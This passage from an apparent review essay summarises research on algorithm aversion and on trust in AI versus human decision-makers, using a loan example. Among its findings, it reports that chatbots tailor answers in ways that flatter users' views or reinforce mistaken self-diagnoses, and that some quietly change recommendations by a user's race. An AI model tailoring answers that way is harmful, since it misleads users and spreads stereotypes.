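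The gap in trust is harder to interpret because two of the four scales used to measure trust, "unbiased" and "predictable", describe aspects of objectivity. If the algorithm scored higher on those two, the human's lead on the other two must have been larger than the average lead across all four. Some of the gap may also reflect a preference for experience, because participants read that the human judge was experienced, whereas the AI was a new system that had been in place for some time.

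### How far the worry is justified

The loan applicant who was ill is comparing the AI with an officer who asks about the missed payments and listens to the answer. A real officer may have too many files to have time to ask. *Unlikely Storyteller* (2026) reports that a typical outpatient neurology visit in China lasts barely three minutes. A doctor can learn little in that time about what makes a patient unusual, while an AI with access to the patient's records could process far more information.

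More data will not help if the records lack the important fact. The bank may have ten years of payment records but nothing about a hospital stay. In the Grove and Meehl review, the few experts who beat a formula usually had extra information of this kind, which supports a limited version of the applicant's complaint. But an officer's extra knowledge can matter a great deal in one case without making officers better overall.

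A decision-maker can be consistent and still attend to the individual. The bank could ask every applicant about illness and give the same answer the same weight. Unforeseen circumstances are harder, because someone needs the discretion to depart from the rule, and that discretion also allows favouritism. An officer who can excuse missed payments for a good reason may find a neighbour's reasons better than a stranger's, or may more readily believe applicants from a similar background. The officer might sincerely describe this as looking at the whole person.

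People may also value individual attention for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Thumbs Up or Down* reports eleven studies of how people react when a company accepts or rejects them. Acceptance pleased them less when it came from an algorithm, because they found it harder to credit the result to themselves. The difference was smaller for rejections. A human's approval may feel like recognition of their own merits, while an algorithm's may feel like meeting the requirements. Worry about being wrongly refused by an AI would not easily explain this pattern alone.

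### Chatbots that tailor their answers

Most of these experiments described a system that people could not explain anything to. Someone using a chatbot can type that they missed payments because they were in hospital, and the reply will take this into account. *The Governance & Behavioral Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence's Hypercustomization Capabilities* (Abels, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2025) calls this sort of tailoring "hypercustomization". If uniqueness neglect causes distrust, chatbots should reduce that distrust, as describing care as personalised did in the medical experiments.

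Some evidence suggests that people trust an AI more when it responds to their individual case. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) cites earlier work in which personalised health advice from an AI increased trust. It also cites complaints from users of mental health chatbots about generic replies and chatbots that remembered nothing between sessions.

Interviews and written answers show that people can see a chatbot as both objective and familiar with their circumstances. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) examines why LGBTQ+ people do or don't ask chatbots for advice on health and relationships. Many participants turned to chatbots because they seemed objective, and some contrasted them with people, whom they saw as biased about gender and sexuality. One wrote that the assistant "knows my history/context" and gave generally unbiased answers. Several others doubted that a chatbot would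 understand their context well enough to answer accurately. One participant saw humans as more biased than chatbots but also doubted that a chatbot would understand their situation.

Knowing facts about a person is also different from sharing a past with them. *Understanding Attitudes and Trust of Generative AI Chatbots for Social Anxiety Support* (2025) describes this difference as a barrier to trust, because therapists get to know their clients over time and chatbots have no comparable history with a user. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations may partly overcome this barrier, but a stored list of facts may not feel like a relationship.

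Tailoring can also lead people to trust an AI more than they should. *Managing generative-AI health information resilience* (2026) uses the term "false personalization" for chatbots that seem to know a user because they repeat back what the user has typed, but that lack examination results or a thorough history. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (2026) similarly warns that answers fitted to a prompt can look like individual medical advice. These users may wrongly assume that the AI has considered everything relevant, which is the opposite of the mistake that patients who resist medical AI may make in assuming it has ignored their case.

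A chatbot that adapts to its user may lose some of the objectivity people valued in it. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (2026) warns that chatbots are highly sensitive to how a question is worded and may reinforce a patient's mistaken self-diagnosis. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) describes a similar risk for researchers, whose AI assistants may search in their terms and rank sources that support their views first. An applicant who tells a chatbot that the bank was unfair may likewise get a sympathetic answer that a neutral reader of the file would not give.

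Tailoring answers to the individual can also bring back prejudice. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, found that several popular chatbots changed their recommendations according to the user's racial identity without making this clear. Some tailoring by background is welcome. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, in *Personalization in Practice*, give the example of people who want a chatbot to respect their culture's food preferences. But using the same information for other recommendations can amplify stereotypes. Users will find this hard to notice because they would have to compare their answers with those the chatbot gives other people.

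## Lack of feeling, moral judgment and accountability

If the bank's AI asks about the four missed payments, takes the hospital stay into account, and still refuses the loan, the applicant can no longer complain that it ignored their case. But they might object that it felt nothing about refusing them, whereas a loan officer might have felt something.

In the Dutch survey, people who thought AI was fairer often gave its lack of feelings as a reason. But the same lack can make an AI look unfit to decide. Something that feels nothing can't care about an applicant. It may also seem unable to tell right from wrong, and nobody can punish it for a terrible decision or make it sorry.

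### No feeling, so no care

Mayer and colleagues call care for the person affected "benevolence", and it seems to require some capacity to feel. Psychologists who study how people perceive minds call this capacity "experience" and distinguish it from "agency", the capacity to think, plan and carry out intentions. Bigman and Gray (2018) proposed in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* that people want moral decision-makers to have both. Machines seem to have some agency but almost no experience.

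They tested this in online experiments with people in the United States and Canada. Participants read that either a human or a machine would make, or had made, a decision affecting someone's life or freedom. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for that human or machine to decide. The average ratings below come from five experiments, each with more than 200 people.

| Decision | Human | Machine |
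|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| A missile strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

People still preferred the human when the surgery succeeded, so they weren't only worried that a machine would cause a bad outcome. However, they may have attributed the success to luck. They also didn't always think it acceptable for a human to decide. When the child died after surgery, the doctor scored below the midpoint of the scale.

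Machines' perceived lack of feeling is only part of why people find their decisions less acceptable, and sometimes a small part. In the parole experiment, participants rated a supercomputer's capacity to feel at 1.20 out of 5 and a human committee's at 3.70. The gap in capacity to think was much smaller, 2.73 compared with 3.88. Mediation analyses linked the machines' lower acceptability to both capacities in most of the experiments, but the relative strength of the two links varied. For parole, the link through thinking was about four times as strong as the link through feeling. In the scenario where the child recovered from surgery, only the link through thinking was statistically significant.

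The best evidence that feeling matters comes from an experiment about a human decision-maker. Bigman and Gray described a colonel who had to decide on a risky missile strike, and randomly varied how well the colonel could think and feel. Participants rated it more acceptable for the colonel to decide when the colonel's capacity for feeling was high (3.24) than when it was low (2.76). The capacity to think had a similar effect. The experiment is stronger evidence of a causal link than the mediation analyses are. It also suggests that people object to coldness in humans as well as machines.

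In another experiment, participants heard a medical computer either speak in a flat voice or speak expressively and claim to have emotions. They rated the expressive computer's capacity to feel higher, though still low (1.95 versus 1.14), but this did not significantly change how acceptable they found its decisions. Bigman and Gray suspect that a machine that seems to feel unnerves people, and that this cancelled out any benefit.

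People judge today's chatbots similarly. For *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults to rate ChatGPT's mental capacities from 1 to 100. The average rating was 59 for capacities related to intelligence, such as reasoning and planning, and 12 for feelings such as fear and happiness. The participants also guessed which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change their answers after seeing advice labelled as ChatGPT's. Those who credited it with more intelligence took more of the advice, while those who credited it with more feeling took slightly less.

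These findings are correlations, and nobody's welfare depended on the answers. Knowing whether Germany has more people than Colombia doesn't require compassion. People may care about an adviser's capacity for feeling mainly when a decision could hurt someone.

### Good moral advice and the standing to decide

People often rated moral advice from language models as more balanced or empathetic than human advice but remained reluctant to give machines moral authority, according to earlier findings cited in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025). That paper studied how language models and people would allocate a scarce organ.

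The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. According to Scientific American, 900 people rated advice from GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, as more moral and trustworthy than his. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) used dilemmas from the same column to examine how much of people's resistance to AI advice remains after they read it.

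They divided 642 people into three groups. In the group that saw only the dilemmas, 72.6% wanted advice from a human expert rather than an AI such as ChatGPT. The second group read advice from both Appiah and the AI, labeled by source, and 53.2% found Appiah's more useful. In the third group, which read the advice without labels, 46.3% did, so the labels made a difference of about seven percentage points. The drop from 72.6% to 53.2% is hard to interpret because the first group said whom they would rather ask, while the second said which answer was more useful.

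That is a fairly small penalty for being an AI, but it fits other evidence that people don't judge moral advice only by its content. Shryock (2025), in *People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making, study finds*, describes research in which people preferred a human moral adviser even when the AI gave the same advice. One concern was that an AI has no human experience to draw on.

A computer that only advises on a moral decision also leaves the final choice to a human. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide on the child's surgery, 64 chose a doctor advised by a computer, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 4 chose the computer.

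Even this reluctance weakened when the machine was clearly better. When the doctor and the computer both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer, but 72% did when its rate was 95%. The advantage had to be obvious, however. When each participant rated only the doctor or only the computer, a computer with a 95% success rate was no more acceptable than one with a 75% rate, even though participants also read that doctors averaged 75%. People may treat a lack of moral standing as a drawback that better results can outweigh, much as Longoni and Bonezzi argued about resistance to medical AI.

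### The wish for someone who can make an exception

People may want a human to decide because a human can set a rule aside. Research by Dietvorst and the psychologist Daniel Bartels, described by Chicago Booth, suggests that people expect an algorithm to maximise a particular outcome. They accept this for finding the fastest route home, but object more when a decision could harm someone or limit their rights, because they think humans are better at weighing harms and rights against each other.

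An experiment with students at a technical university in early 2020 tested the wish for discretion with real money. Pairs of "workers" earned a joint sum by moving sliders on a screen, and a computer doubled one partner's earnings at random. This raised a question of fairness, because the lucky partner had not earned the extra money. Before the work began, other students, the "deciders", each proposed one of six rules for dividing the joint sum, and a computer picked one proposal by lottery.

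Each of the 60 workers could pay ten cents to choose who would apply the rule. The computer would apply it automatically. A human decider would first see what each partner had earned, and could then switch to another of the six rules. Thirty-three workers chose the human, 11 chose the computer, and 16 chose not to pay. They knew that people had proposed the rule and that the computer couldn't change it, so they had little reason to fear hidden discrimination by the machine. Although the procedure was transparent, they did not know which rule the lottery had picked.

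In a follow-up with 58 workers, the human decider could still change the rule but would lose a €10 payment for doing so. Most workers (39) now paid for neither option, while 8 chose the human and 11 the computer. The workers seem to have wanted a decider who was free to make an exception, and cared little whether a human or a computer applied a fixed rule. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two samples were small and the researchers recruited them separately.

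Workers who hoped for mercy may have been too optimistic. Only 4 of the 20 deciders who could freely change the rule did so, and all 4 went back to the rule they had originally proposed. They seem to have been insisting on their own idea of fairness more than responding to the two workers. Discretion may also affect how much people work. Workers under the human decider positioned about 19 sliders on average, compared with 28 under the computer. The researchers suggest that weaker performers expected leniency, but many workers had chosen their own decider, so it is unclear whether the prospect of leniency made anyone work less.

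### Blame, punishment and argument

An applicant who thinks a loan officer acted unfairly can demand an explanation, argue back, or complain to a manager who can discipline the officer. If the bank's AI made the decision, the applicant can blame the bank, but nobody can shame or punish the AI.

*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) links perceived agency to moral responsibility, and its measure of agency includes the ability to tell right from wrong. If people think an AI lacks that ability, they may see little point in blaming it and may prefer a decision-maker they can hold responsible.

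The follow-up experiment with the sliders gives this explanation little support. If workers had mainly wanted someone to blame, they should have preferred the human decider even when changing the rule was costly, but they didn't. This is a weak test, though, because someone who applies a rule picked by lottery has done little to deserve blame.

Blame might also influence the people who make decisions. A manager who has to dismiss staff could let an algorithm choose them and then blame it for the choice. Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, tested whether people would do this by asking 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany to imagine running the technology department of a large company. Participants had to predict the performance of ten employees to decide whom to promote or whom to dismiss. They could make the predictions themselves or leave them to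 an algorithm that was about as accurate as a human.

If people delegate to avoid blame, they should delegate dismissals more often than promotions. The difference was not statistically significant (25% delegated dismissals and 21% delegated promotions), so the results do not support the blame explanation. Overall, 77% of participants kept the decision for themselves, and their confidence in human and algorithmic forecasts predicted their choice much better than the type of decision did.

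The experiment doesn't rule out that managers use algorithms to avoid blame. The employees were imaginary, so no one could be angry with the participants, who also had a better chance of winning a gift voucher if they predicted well. The experiment also doesn't show whether the people affected by such decisions want someone to blame. An employee might distrust an algorithm because it gives the manager an excuse.

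Giving reasons is the part of accountability that a chatbot can most easily imitate. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) asked 165 people in Russia to answer moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some first heard answers from a group of actors posing as participants, and others heard them from a synthetic voice they believed was an AI. The supposed AI had more influence when it gave a sentence or two of reasoning, and its influence was then comparable to that of the group of actors.

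People will listen to moral reasons from an AI, but an applicant who wants to contest a refusal also needs a decision-maker that can recognise a good objection and has the power to reverse the decision. A chatbot that only explains the bank's decisions cannot reverse them.

### No greed or spite either

A lack of feeling also rules out some bad motives. The loan officer who might pity an applicant might also resent them, or approve a bad loan to earn a commission. An AI feels no resentment and has no desire for a commission. People may even find bad news easier to accept from an AI because it can't have meant to hurt them.

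In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) argue that this advantage matters most when an AI enforces moral rules that others have already made. They asked 302 Americans to imagine a clothing company that wanted to keep forced labour out of its supply chain, although cheaper suppliers would increase its profits. Half were told that the company had adopted outside standards and needed someone to check that it followed them, and the rest that it had no standards yet and needed someone to set them. Participants then rated whether a human or an AI would produce more ethical outcomes, on a scale from 0 (fully favouring the human) to 100 (fully favouring the AI).

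Participants clearly favoured the human for the moral decision of setting the standards, where the average was 34.47. The average for checking compliance was 46.89, too close to the midpoint to show a clear preference.

Participants' reasons also differed between the two tasks. They mentioned the AI's lack of ulterior motives in 35% of answers about compliance and 18% of answers about moral decisions. The belief that moral situations are too emotional, subjective or complex for an AI appeared in 52% of answers about moral decisions and 33% of those about compliance.

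In four earlier experiments, Nyilasy and colleagues did find that participants preferred AI for compliance work. When a bank used an AI to check its ethical conduct, for example, participants rated how appropriate this was and how willing they would be to bank there at an average of 5.24 out of 7, compared with 4.21 when an executive did the checking. But participants had read that the company paid its executives according to profit, which gave the human an obvious reason to cheat. Everett was described without such a bonus, and participants no longer preferred the AI. People may prefer an AI to a human with a conflict of interest, but not to an honest human.

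The researchers also tried to test the role of motives directly, by telling some participants that the AI or the executive had previously put financial gain ahead of ethics. They expected this to remove the AI's advantage. Ratings of both fell sharply, but the AI stayed about 0.3 points ahead. The test is inconclusive because participants still thought the executive had worse motives than the AI. It does show that people can suspect an AI of ulterior motives. Participants who read about the AI's past conduct rated their suspicion of its motives at 4.84 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.89 among those who did not.

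An AI's freedom from greed and spite should therefore matter most when people already agree on a rule and the main danger is that someone will bend it, such as when checking whether loan officers approved their friends' applications. Compassion and discretion matter more when people disagree about what the rule should be, or when following it would be cruel in a particular case. Examples include deciding whether a borrower deserves a second chance and whether a morally controversial investment is acceptable.

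Accountability matters for both kinds of task, but the person who answers for a decision need not have made it. A bank could let an AI check its officers' loans and still appoint a person to hear the officers' objections and correct the AI's mistakes. That person would also need the authority to question the rule the AI applies, because the AI's lack of greed is no protection if the bank has instructed it to put profit first.

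## Unclear reasoning, visible errors and loss of control

An applicant could accept that the bank's AI is impartial, considered the hospital stay and has no bad motives, and still not trust it. They may not understand how it reached its answer, know that it wrongly refused a neighbour last year, or dislike being unable to adjust the result. None of these complaints is about favouritism, prejudice or moodiness, so the applicant can make all of them and still call the AI objective.

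*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists five causes. People want to decide for themselves, they don't know why algorithms perform well, and they forgive a human's error more readily than an algorithm's. The other two causes are moral or emotional discomfort and the belief that some experts know things an algorithm doesn't.

### The illusion of understanding a human's reasoning

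In 2013 Eric Loomis, an American, pleaded guilty to operating a vehicle without the owner's consent and received a six-year sentence. The length depended partly on an algorithm that rated him as highly likely to reoffend. Loomis appealed because the algorithm was proprietary, so nobody outside the company that made it could see how it calculated the rating.

In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) point out that judges evaluate defendants every day without explaining how, and that this seems to worry people less than when an algorithm does it. In three experiments in the paper's supplement, participants demanded more transparency from an algorithm than from a judge, a recruiter or a radiologist doing the same job.

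The researchers suspected that people overestimate how well they understand other people's decisions. They tested this with a method from research on mechanical devices, which people often think they understand until they have to explain them in detail. Each of the three experiments had about 400 online workers. Some rated their understanding of a decision-maker from 1 to 7 straight away, while others first had to explain how the decision-maker worked.

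| Task | Human, no explanation first | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, no explanation first | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Assessing video interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosing disease from scans | 4.69 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 2.61 |

When people had to explain how the human and the algorithm made decisions, their ratings of their own understanding fell by about two points for the human and about one point or less for the algorithm. They knew little about either, but they noticed this sooner with the algorithm.

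Bonezzi and colleagues think this happens because people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another human does something similar. In another experiment, they told half the participants that ordinary people are good at judging whether someone will reoffend, and told the other half that ordinary people are very bad at it. The first group rated their understanding of a judge higher than the second group did (4.64 compared with 3.76), but the two groups rated their understanding of an algorithm about the same (3.96 and 3.99). Asking people to write about how they differed from a radiologist also made them less sure that they understood radiologists, but did not change how well they thought they understood an algorithm.

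Some of the trust gap may therefore come from unearned confidence in humans. The applicant probably doesn't know how the bank's loan officer weighs a missed payment either, but can easily imagine doing the officer's job.

### Robots in a hospital pharmacy

In *The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI*, Gong, Tang and Peng (2024) asked 200 patients at a large public hospital in western China whether they wanted pharmacists or AI robots to prepare drugs for intravenous infusion. The patients learned that the two performed about equally well, that neither cost anything, and that they would not meet whoever prepared the drugs. Even so, 187 of them (93.5%) chose the pharmacists.

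In an online experiment, 140 people imagined needing an infusion and read that either pharmacists or robots would prepare it. Average trust was 5.76 out of 7 for the pharmacists and 4.79 for the robots. A separate experiment with 130 people found almost the same gap, 5.75 to 4.78. Participants in that experiment also rated their own understanding of the service, at 5.24 for the pharmacists and 4.41 for the robots. But on a three-question quiz, they averaged 1.14 correct answers about the pharmacists and 0.95 about the robots, which is about what they would have scored by guessing, since each question had three options.

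In the researchers' mediation analysis, how well participants felt they understood the pharmacists or robots accounted for 0.61 points of the gap in trust, leaving 0.38 unexplained. These figures are tentative because participants rated their trust first and may then have claimed to understand whatever they already trusted. The trust questionnaire also asked whether the pharmacists or robots would put the patient's needs first and admit a mistake. A robot could score badly on those questions even if people understood it well.

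Another 130 people rated their understanding before and after explaining how the drugs are prepared. Their rating fell from 5.65 to 4.51 for the pharmacists but stayed at about 3.3 for the robots. The gap shrank by roughly half, so the illusion of understanding humans explained only part of it. People also seem to find AI hard to understand in its own right. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, by Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, reports five experiments with 2,699 participants and likewise attributes resistance to medical AI to both causes.

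### What explanations change

If people distrust an AI because they don't understand it, an explanation should help. Gong and colleagues gave some participants a consent form that explained the infusion service. The form raised participants' sense that they understood the robots from 3.72 to 5.19. The rise for the pharmacists, from 5.06 to 5.56, was not statistically significant. The estimated loss of trust from not understanding the robots fell from 0.74 points to 0.20.

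Explanations can also increase trust when the decision goes against someone. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine losing a court case in which the judge had used AI, according to *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource. Some participants were told how the AI worked, others were told how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust averaged 2.72 without an explanation and 3.60 with one. The intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, compared with 4.46 and 4.33 in the two groups that received one.

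Even with an explanation, emotional trust stayed below the midpoint of the scale, and most people probably still leaned towards appealing. The press release also includes no comparison with a judge working without AI. Explaining that judge's ruling might have raised trust just as much. Explanations would then make AI more acceptable, but people would still trust a judge working without it more.

The researchers attribute 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust to respect. People may trust a court more because it took the trouble to explain itself, even if they learned little from the explanation. Explanations would then be useful for courts, but their effect on trust would be poor evidence that ignorance caused the distrust.

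Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that people felt they understood an algorithm merely because they believed they could look up how it works. They warn that this feeling can lead people to rely on an algorithm without good reason. A bank could therefore gain trust by adding a "How we decided" button, even if few customers press it.

Understanding how a model works doesn't always make people rely on it more. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) reports experiments in which people who could see the workings of a simple model predicted its output better but didn't follow it more closely. They were also worse at spotting and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. An applicant who wants to know whether the bank's AI made a mistake might therefore learn more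 from a short list of the facts it used than from its full formula.

### Reactions to visible errors

Explanations do not make people trust an AI more once they have seen it fail. The term "algorithm aversion" comes from five experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. First, some participants saw how accurate their own forecasts were for 15 students, some saw how accurate the model's were, some saw both, and some saw neither. They then chose whether a bonus of up to $10 would depend on their own later forecasts or on the model's.

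People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, although it would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly reduce their willingness to bet on their own forecasts. Across all five experiments, the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better.

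In most of these experiments, participants chose between the model's forecasts and their own, so the results could reflect pride in their own judgment. But the same pattern appeared when people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's, which is closer to choosing between the bank's AI and a loan officer.

Participants still regarded the model as objective and rated it better than the human at weighing information consistently, but they thought the human was better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. They may have expected the human to correct errors with experience and the model to repeat them.

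Participants also began with very high expectations. In one experiment, 1,036 people predicted how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. Those who had not yet seen any forecasts expected the model to get about 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves about 17. The model got 6 right and the participants about 2. People who saw the model's results lowered their estimate for it to about 15, and people who saw only their own results lowered their estimate for themselves to about 8. Both estimates fell by about half, but when people rated their confidence, only their confidence in the model fell significantly.

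Later evidence on whether people forgive algorithms less readily than they forgive humans is mixed. Sunstein and Gaffe cite a 2022 study by Chacon and colleagues as evidence that people are more likely to return to a human than to an algorithm after bad advice. They add that some of this apparent forgiveness may be necessity, because a misdiagnosed patient will still need a doctor the next time they fall ill.

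Mok and colleagues did not clearly find lower forgiveness for ordinary, unbiased mistakes in their American loan experiment. Dietvorst and colleagues also got weaker results in some earlier studies, so they repeated the airline experiment with more people and confirmed the effect.

### A preference for near-perfect answers

People may also reject a more accurate AI because of how they judge the size of an error. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, report nine studies with 4,820 participants on what they call diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before. In Chicago Booth's example, a perfect forecast seems much better than one off by 2, but a forecast off by 10 seems only a little better than one off by 12.

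Suppose a shopkeeper wants a forecast of next month's sales before applying for a loan. The bank's AI is always off by $4,000. A human adviser is exactly right half the time and off by $9,000 the other half, for an average error of $4,500. A shopkeeper who wanted the smaller average error would therefore choose the AI.

Now suppose the shopkeeper's annoyance grows with the square root of the error, measured in thousands of dollars. The first $4,000 of error causes 2 units of annoyance, and the next $5,000 adds only 1 more. The expected annoyance is:

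AI: √4 = 2

Human adviser: (0.5 × √0) + (0.5 × √9) = 1.5

The shopkeeper chooses the human adviser, who is worse on average but has a 50% chance of giving a perfect answer. The AI's consistency, which people often see as part of its objectivity, is a disadvantage here.

This preference should reduce people's use of AI most when outcomes are hard to predict, because even the best possible algorithm will then rarely be almost exactly right. Dietvorst and Bharti found that people were less likely to use the best algorithm in less predictable tasks. Unpredictability also makes it harder for a human to be exactly right, but participants often believed that their own predictions were more likely to be perfect. According to Chicago Booth, some chose their own predictions even though they recognised that the algorithm was more accurate on average.

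This explanation doesn't fit the earlier experiments on visible errors, where participants thought the model was more likely than a human to make a perfect prediction, yet many still bet on the human. The explanation also applies mainly to numerical estimates, because a decision to approve or refuse a loan can be right or wrong but not nearly perfect.

Diminishing sensitivity to error does not necessarily favour humans, either. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports 16 studies in which people tended to predict the most likely outcome rather than the average, and preferred statistical models built to do the same. Engineers usually build models to avoid large errors. If they instead built an AI to be almost exactly right as often as possible, people might trust it more, even though it would sometimes be badly wrong.

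### Control over the output

People are much more willing to use an imperfect model if they can change its answers a little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked 288 people to forecast how well 20 real high school students had done on a maths test. Participants could earn up to $5 for accuracy and could use a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

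Among participants who had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using only their own, 32% chose the model. Among those who could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, as did 73% of those who could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts. Participants who could adjust every forecast changed the forecasts by less than 5 percentiles on average. Participants who could make changes had more accurate forecasts and earned larger bonuses than those who couldn't, because more of them used the model.

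In a later experiment, the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference to how many people chose the model. People apparently wanted some way to correct the model when they thought it was wrong, rather than a lot of control over every forecast.

This finding is more useful for explaining a loan officer's distrust of AI than an applicant's. Sunstein and Gaffe note that the desire for agency matters when people choose between an algorithm and their own judgment, not when they choose between an algorithm and another human. The applicant decides nothing in either case, although they may feel they could persuade an officer. Sunstein and Gaffe also suggest that some people want the opposite of agency. Someone who finds managing savings stressful may be glad to leave the decisions to an automated adviser.

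Sunstein and Gaffe list control, ignorance and forgiveness separately, but changing one can affect the others. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who could adjust a model kept their confidence in it after it made a mistake, so control seems to make people more forgiving. Sunstein and Gaffe cite another study in which letting people choose how to train an algorithm reduced their aversion to it about as much as letting them adjust its output. They suggest that people trusted the algorithm because they had learned more about it, but the choice also gave people control, which could explain the result too.

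A remedy for one problem can also worsen another. Someone who understands an algorithm may feel more comfortable with it but also more qualified to overrule it. Publishing an AI's record could show people how well it performs but also make its errors more visible. Comparing only overall success rates may avoid drawing attention to individual errors. Most people chose Bigman and Gray's medical computer over a doctor when they saw its much higher success rate next to the doctor's. In the admissions experiment, people watched the errors one at a time, and most did not choose the model even after seeing it outperform the human. The two tasks differ in too many ways to show that the format caused the different choices.

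### More caution towards AI advice

People may be warier of AI advice than of human advice even when they have the final say. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) showed 46 people X-rays of arms, legs, hands and feet, each with advice on whether a bone was broken. The advice supposedly came from an AI in one half of the experiment and from other participants in the other. It was right about two-thirds of the time. Participants pressed one of two keys to agree or disagree.

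Participants agreed with both advisers about equally often, but took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to the AI. To find out why, the researchers fitted a decision-making model in which evidence for agreeing and evidence for disagreeing build up separately, and whichever reaches its threshold first determines the response.

A slower response could have several causes. People might find the evidence less convincing when an AI gave the advice, so it would build up more slowly. They might be prejudiced against the AI and start closer to the threshold for disagreeing. Or they might be more cautious and need more evidence for either answer, which would raise both thresholds.

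The results suggested that people were more cautious with AI advice. When the advice was correct, the estimated distance to the threshold for agreeing was 3.51 units for human advice and 3.90 for AI advice. Evidence built up at about 4 units per second for both, so the extra 0.39 units would take roughly a tenth of a second, close to the measured delay. The thresholds for disagreeing were also somewhat higher with AI advice, though the difference was less clear when the advice was correct.

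The researchers repeated the experiment with 46 other people, who read that the human advice came from trained radiologists. Responses to the AI were again slower, this time by 47 milliseconds, but the evidence for higher thresholds was weaker. The threshold for rejecting correct advice may even have been lower with the AI. Participants agreed less often with the AI in one situation, when the advice correctly said that the bone was intact. They accepted this advice 92% of the time from radiologists and 88% of the time from the AI.

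These effects are small. People's general tendency to agree with advice was 5 to 30 times as strong as their extra caution towards AI. A programming error in the first experiment also made the human advice slightly more accurate than the AI's (67% compared with 64%). The researchers did not check whether participants believed the labels.

The reason for this caution is also unclear. People may be less sure how accurate an AI is, which would fit the finding that they feel they understand it less. But van Maanen and colleagues point out that people might instead take longer because they consider AI advice more valuable and ignoring it a more serious mistake.

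## When perceived impartiality makes people prefer the AI

Caution towards AI advice doesn't always make people use less of it. In some experiments, people follow an algorithm more closely than they follow other people, choose it to make decisions about them, or react better to bad news when it comes from an algorithm. The belief that AI is impartial could explain some of these results, although other beliefs sometimes explain them just as well.

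When 202 people guessed a stranger's weight, their average weight on advice was 0.45 if Logg and colleagues attributed the advice to an algorithm and 0.30 if they attributed it to earlier participants. This algorithm appreciation also appeared when participants forecast the rank of songs on the Billboard chart and when they predicted how one stranger would judge another as a romantic partner. Romantic attraction is highly subjective, so people evidently don't accept algorithms only for objective tasks. Logg and colleagues also asked researchers in the field to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and the researchers expected participants to rely more on human advice.

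The effect weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals relied on the algorithm less than ordinary participants did, which made their estimates less accurate. Logg and colleagues also note that in the original experiments on algorithm aversion, people who had not seen the model make mistakes chose it more often than they chose a human.

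These results are weak evidence about impartiality, because an adviser has nothing to gain from misjudging a stranger's weight. Participants may just have expected the algorithm to be more accurate.

### Preferring an AI to a biased human

Impartiality should matter more when someone is deciding who gets a job or a loan. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*, asked 118 people to imagine applying to two companies, one where an experienced human resources manager would decide by personal judgment and one where an AI would decide using large amounts of data. Participants rated the AI's procedure as more impartial, averaging 4.18 on a scale from −10 (the human) to +10 (the AI), yet 76.7% wanted the manager to decide about them.

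Here the same people answered both questions, so their answers can be compared. The average rating was 4.18 on a scale with a maximum of 10, so at least 41% of participants must have rated the AI as more impartial. Only 23.3% chose the AI, so at least 18% of the whole sample must have rated it as more impartial and still chosen the manager, and the true share is probably much larger.

People can choose a decision-maker for reasons other than trust. Participants also thought the manager gave them a better chance of getting the job, and one explained, "The machine doesn't take into account my charm." Some may have chosen the manager because they hoped for a little partiality in their favour.

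Claudy and colleagues tested this by telling 369 people that a human decision-maker favoured certain demographic groups and that an AI ignored demographics. Participants then chose between the two for decisions about hiring, layoffs, university admissions and loans.

| The human's bias | Chose the human | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
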